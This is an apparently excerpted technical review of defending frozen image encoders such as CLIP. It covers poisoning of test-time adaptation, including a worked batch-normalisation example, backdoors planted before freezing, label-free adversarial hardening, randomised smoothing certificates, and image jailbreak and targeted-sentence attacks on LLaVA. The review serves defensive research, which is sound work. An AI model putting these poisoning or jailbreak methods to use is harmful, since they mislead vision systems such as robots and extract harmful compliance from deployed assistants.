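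Developers could also harden the encoder once, before freezing it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* aims for a single encoder that is robust to adversarial images that still work after fine-tuning, across many tasks and without retraining for each one. The downstream system could then learn from the hardened embeddings from the start, so there would be no old embeddings to preserve.

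Replacing the encoder on a fixed monthly schedule has little benefit in any of these cases. If the weights are public, the attacker can download each new version as soon as the operator does. If they are secret, the best time to replace the encoder is after a leak or a detected attack. The operator needs to have a sufficiently different encoder ready by then, and a downstream system that has already passed its tests with the new encoder.

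## What defenders gain from weights that stay fixed

A frozen encoder helps its owner as well as its attackers. Nobody can corrupt its weights by sending it bad inputs. The owner can make it resistant to attack once and keep that resistance, and old test results still describe the encoder in use.

### Poisoning a model that keeps learning

A model trained on clear pictures makes more mistakes when the camera lens gets dirty or snow starts to fall. Test-time adaptation is meant to fix this by letting the model adjust itself to the unlabelled pictures it receives, so anyone who can send the model a picture can also influence what it learns.

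Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each internal number z, such a layer calculates

z_out = (z − μ) / s

where μ is the mean of that number and s is its standard deviation. An ordinary network keeps the μ and s from its training. Most test-time adaptation methods recalculate both from the current batch of pictures, so the result for one picture depends on the others.

Suppose z normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network treats a positive z_out as evidence of a stop sign. A picture of a stop sign has z = 1, but an attacker has put ten pictures with z = 40 into the same batch of 200. The batch mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 8.8, which lowers the stop sign's z_out from 1 to −0.11. The network therefore misses the stop sign, even though the attacker did not alter its picture.

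Some methods also adjust a few of the network's weights after each batch, for example to make its predictions more confident. Those adjustments carry over, so a malicious picture can affect people who use the model later.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this weakness into an attack. They used gradients to design malicious pictures that would make the model give one chosen, unaltered picture a particular wrong label. They tested it on standard picture collections with added noise, fog and other corruptions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across six adaptation methods:

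| Malicious pictures in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | not reported | not reported | 58–81% |
| 10 (5%) | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 (10%) | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93% | 100% | not reported |

An attacker can also try to spoil the results for everyone. On ImageNet-C, a batch with 10% malicious pictures raised the error rate on the other pictures from 43–48% to 70–79%. The malicious pictures in these tests could look like anything, but even when changes were limited to 8/255, 32 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 were enough for a success rate near 100%.

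Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model's current weights and could see every picture in the batch, including the victim's. The attacker in Nguyen and Nguyen's *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) has only the public model that the service started from and can't see anyone else's pictures. This attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small pattern that could go on a physical object, and tries to make the adapted model give every picture with that trigger the same wrong label.

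When half of each batch was malicious, the attack worked 88% to 97% of the time on ImageNet-C. When the malicious share varied at random between 10% and 50%, it worked about 60% of the time on average, falling to about 38% when most shares were near 10%. One defence, averaging the weights over many updates, cut the success rate on CIFAR-10-C to about 13%, but the attackers raised it back to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping their images. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies models that adapt separately for each user, also warns that learning online without labels gives attackers new ways to attack.

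Wu and colleagues tried three defences on ImageNet-C. Starting from an adversarially trained model cut the attack's success rate by about 80% when a batch had 8 malicious pictures, but with 32 the attack still worked more than 70% of the time. The other two defences amount to partial freezing. One mixes the batch mean with the mean from training:

μ = τ · μ_train + (1 − τ) · μ_batch

With τ = 0.6, the mean in the stop-sign example is 0.8 instead of 2, so z_out stays slightly above zero. At τ = 1, the other pictures in the batch don't affect the mean. The second defense uses only the training values in the last few layers. Together, the two defenses reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary model, with little loss of accuracy.

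With a fully frozen encoder, an attacker can make the system misread a picture only by altering that picture or the scene in it. But these experiments used fairly small networks with batch normalisation. CLIP's usual image encoder normalises each picture separately, so an attacker could corrupt an adapting version only through its weight updates, and these experiments provide much less evidence about that route. A model that adapts to one picture at a time and then returns to its original weights would also prevent one picture from affecting how it reads another. The results are a reason not to let a model learn from strangers' inputs, but they don't count against occasionally installing a new encoder trained on vetted data.

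### Poisoning before the freeze

Freezing an encoder does not protect against training data that someone corrupted before the freeze. An attacker who can add pictures to the training set may be able to plant a backdoor, so that the encoder behaves normally unless a picture contains a trigger. Freezing the encoder afterwards will not remove the backdoor.

CLIP was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need more than 12 years without a break, and someone who controlled one pair in a million would control 400 pairs. These figures don't show how many pairs a backdoor would need, but nobody can rule one out by looking through the data.

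Freezing limits when an attacker can change the weights undetected. The owner can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file, and anyone can later use it to check that the file hasn't changed. A checksum can't show that the weights were clean to begin with. It is also much less useful for a model that adapts, because the weights are supposed to change and a checksum can't distinguish malicious changes from intended ones.

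### Hardening an encoder once

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found a way to do adversarial training on an image encoder without labels. They start with a copy of the original encoder and train it to reduce

L(θ, x) = max ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the copy, and ε is the perturbation budget. Training repeats these steps:

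1. Calculate the original encoder's embedding of an unaltered picture.
2. Use ten steps of projected gradient descent to find a change δ that moves the copy's embedding as far as possible from it.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to bring that embedding back towards the original one.

Because δ can be zero, L is at least ‖f_θ(x) − f₀(x)‖². Reducing L therefore also keeps the embeddings of unaltered pictures close to the original ones, so developers can put the hardened encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The hardening took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP.

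An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match attacked pictures with the names of ImageNet's categories. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that TeCoA generalises poorly to other categories and makes vision-language models worse. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the label-free method as a way to avoid overfitting to the training categories.

Schlarmann and colleagues hardened one encoder with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255. Each cell of the table gives the score on unaltered pictures first and the score under attack at 4/255 second. The first three rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the last is CLIP's own accuracy averaged over 13 picture collections:

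| Test | Original CLIP | Hardened at 2/255 | Hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 / 0.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 68.3 / 30.5 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 37.1 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 27.6 / 10.9 |
| Classification | 73.1 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 20.5 | 61.1 / 32.4 |

The attackers in these tests had the hardened weights, but attacks computed on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder did very little against a hardened one. These images cut LLaVA's caption score to 3.1 with the original encoder, but it scored 105.3 on the same images with the encoder hardened at 4/255.

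Classification accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on average, but the loss varied widely. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 63% to 18%, where random guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. An operator with a specialised task should therefore test the hardened encoder on that task before freezing it.

Hardening did much better against attempts to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as a link to a website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attack. All 150 attempts worked against the original CLIP at a budget of 4/255, and none worked against the encoder hardened at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

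The researchers also tested image jailbreaks with much larger perturbations. LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With the hardened encoder, it complied with 15 and 23 respectively, compared with 13 when the image was not attacked. They call this test preliminary because better jailbreak attacks might succeed more often.

### What later methods reach

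Current work still builds on the label-free loss. For example, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines it with TeCoA. But further fine-tuning methods may add little. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that at 8/255, LLaVA with the original CLIP fails almost completely. The paper's own method beats the 2024 one by an average of 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on questions.

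Training the encoder on attacked pictures from the start helps more. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with a very large collection of pictures and captions from the internet. The table again gives accuracy on unaltered pictures first and under attack at 4/255 second:

| Pictures | Original CLIP | *Robust CLIP*, hardened at 4/255 | *Double Visual Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|
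| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 76.6% / 0% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 89.1% / 0% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 71.7% / 0% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 77.5% / 0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |

The newest encoder is larger and had different training data, so the improvement isn't entirely due to adversarial training. It lost less than two percentage points on ordinary photographs but 31 on the difficult ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. The extra computation is easier to justify if many developers will use the encoder for years.

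Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that requiring an encoder's embeddings to stay close to those of CLIP limits how robust it can become. They trained LLaVA's connecting network and language model to work with encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial training without this restriction. Under strong attacks, this improved caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7 percentage points over encoders that stay compatible with CLIP. Developers who harden and freeze an encoder before building the rest of the system can get this benefit without discarding earlier work.

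Adversarial training of the whole vision-language model doesn't seem to substitute for a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, performance fell on both attacked and unaltered pictures. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the same approach produced a completely broken model. Both teams improved robustness further when they started from a hardened encoder.

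Malik and colleagues also found that strong random changes to each input image protected an ordinary LLaVA about as well as a robust encoder did. Their attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the random changes. An attacker who did know could average over them, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work once it became public.

### How long test results last

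If an operator tests a frozen encoder on 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and finds no failures, the operator can be fairly confident that the failure rate for such pictures is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The conclusion still holds a year later if the weights and the kind of pictures are the same. An operator who changed the weights every week would need to run 3,000 tests each week, or 156,000 a year, to make the same claim about every version.

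Attackers choose their pictures deliberately, however, so a low failure rate on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a module will resist attacks. Testing it against known attacks gives better evidence, but someone may invent a stronger attack while the weights stay the same. A mathematical guarantee would still hold, because it covers every change to a picture up to a certain size.

### Randomised smoothing

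Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee for a classifier. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

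R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the returned answer. Lengths are straight-line distances, as before, but with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee works because altering the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. After a shift of length r, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) of the copies still receive the original answer. At r = 0.64 this lower bound has fallen from 90% to 50%, so beyond that point another answer could become the most common.

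The classifier has to work well on noisy pictures, and noise with σ = 0.5 is heavy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary classifiers can't handle the noise. Developers can train the classifier on noisy pictures or remove the noise before classification.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, extended the method to frozen encoders by averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies. They measure a score S, which is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the embedding and 0.5 if noisy embeddings are on average at right angles to the original. The cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding of an altered picture and the original embedding stays at 0.5 or above for any change up to length

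R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.674)

For a picture with S = 0.943 and σ = 0.5, R is about 0.45. That is close to the reported average for CLIP, 0.455, with small trained networks added to remove noise before the encoder and correct its output afterwards. With these networks, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.514. Without them, the averages were only 0.101 for CLIP and 0.134 for SigLIP 2. A cosine of 0.5 allows a considerable change in the embedding, so a language model could still give a different answer.

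### Why retraining voids the certificate

The theorems apply to any classifier or encoder, but p_A and S depend on the weights. If an update lowers p_A for a picture from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises p_B to 0.4, R drops from 0.64 to 0.13, and an operator who doesn't measure again will still rely on 0.64. An update could also raise R, and the operator can't tell from the old certificate which happened.

An operator has to measure a frozen encoder only once, which saves a lot of computing. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 pictures, which is 25 million encoder runs for each combination of encoder and noise level.

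Freezing helps less with pictures that arrive while the system is running. A certificate covers a single picture, so the operator needs a new one for each new picture even if the weights haven't changed. At OpenVLA's six frames a second, 10,000 copies of every frame would mean 60,000 runs a second. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss, which would still mean 60 to 600 runs a second. A certificate remains useful only if its picture stays in use, as a robot's goal photograph does.

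### How small the guarantees are

A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the changes made by the attacks described so far. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4/255 gives a change of length 6.1, almost ten times the radius. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the same picture, would move each value by less than half a colour level.

Patches are much further out of reach:

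| Change to the picture | Length | Multiple of the 0.64 radius |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, each value changed by 0.5 | 43 | 68 |

Better measurements wouldn't help much. If the classifier gave the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, the operator could be 99.9% confident that p_A was at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.6, which is too small to cover one pixel turning from black to white. To cover the patch at p_A = 0.9, σ would have to be about 34 times the full range of pixel values, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise. Protection against patches needs a guarantee that limits the area of the change instead of its length.

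In practice, smoothing can resist changes longer than the certified radius, but how much longer depends on the attack. Xia and colleagues ran two attacks on their protected CLIP encoder, with full access to its weights, and counted how often the cosine similarity stayed above 0.5. For changes of length 8, it stayed above 0.5 for 79.8% of pictures under the ordinary gradient attack, but for only 5.4% under APGD, which adjusts its step size as it goes. The weights were the same in both tests. An operator who had tried only the first attack would have had a reproducible result but would have badly overestimated the encoder's robustness.

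### Whether hardening removes the attacker's advantage

Hardening makes an attack take more work, and how much more depends on what the attacker wants. The added work is small if any misread photograph will do and the attacker has a copy of the encoder to test attacks on. At 4/255, attacks made the original CLIP misclassify every ImageNet photograph. They spoiled half of the photographs that the encoder from *Robust CLIP* would otherwise have classified correctly, and about a fifth of those that the encoder from *Double Visual Defense* would have. Even against the *Double Visual Defense* encoder, the attacker needs to prepare only about five photographs to get one that works, at a few seconds or even a few minutes each.

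Hardening is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who needs the system to fail on one particular photograph or to output a chosen sentence. An attacker with only one photograph can't discard the failures and use the rest. That attacker could try a larger perturbation or a patch, but people are more likely to notice either.

Hardening a model may also change what the altered pictures look like. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their hardened vision-language model with ordinary pixel changes, readable words sometimes appeared in the pictures. Apparently, the easiest way to mislead the model was to write something in the image. A person could spot the words, but a robot working alone may have nobody watching. An attacker could also put up a printed sign, which requires no computation or access to the weights.
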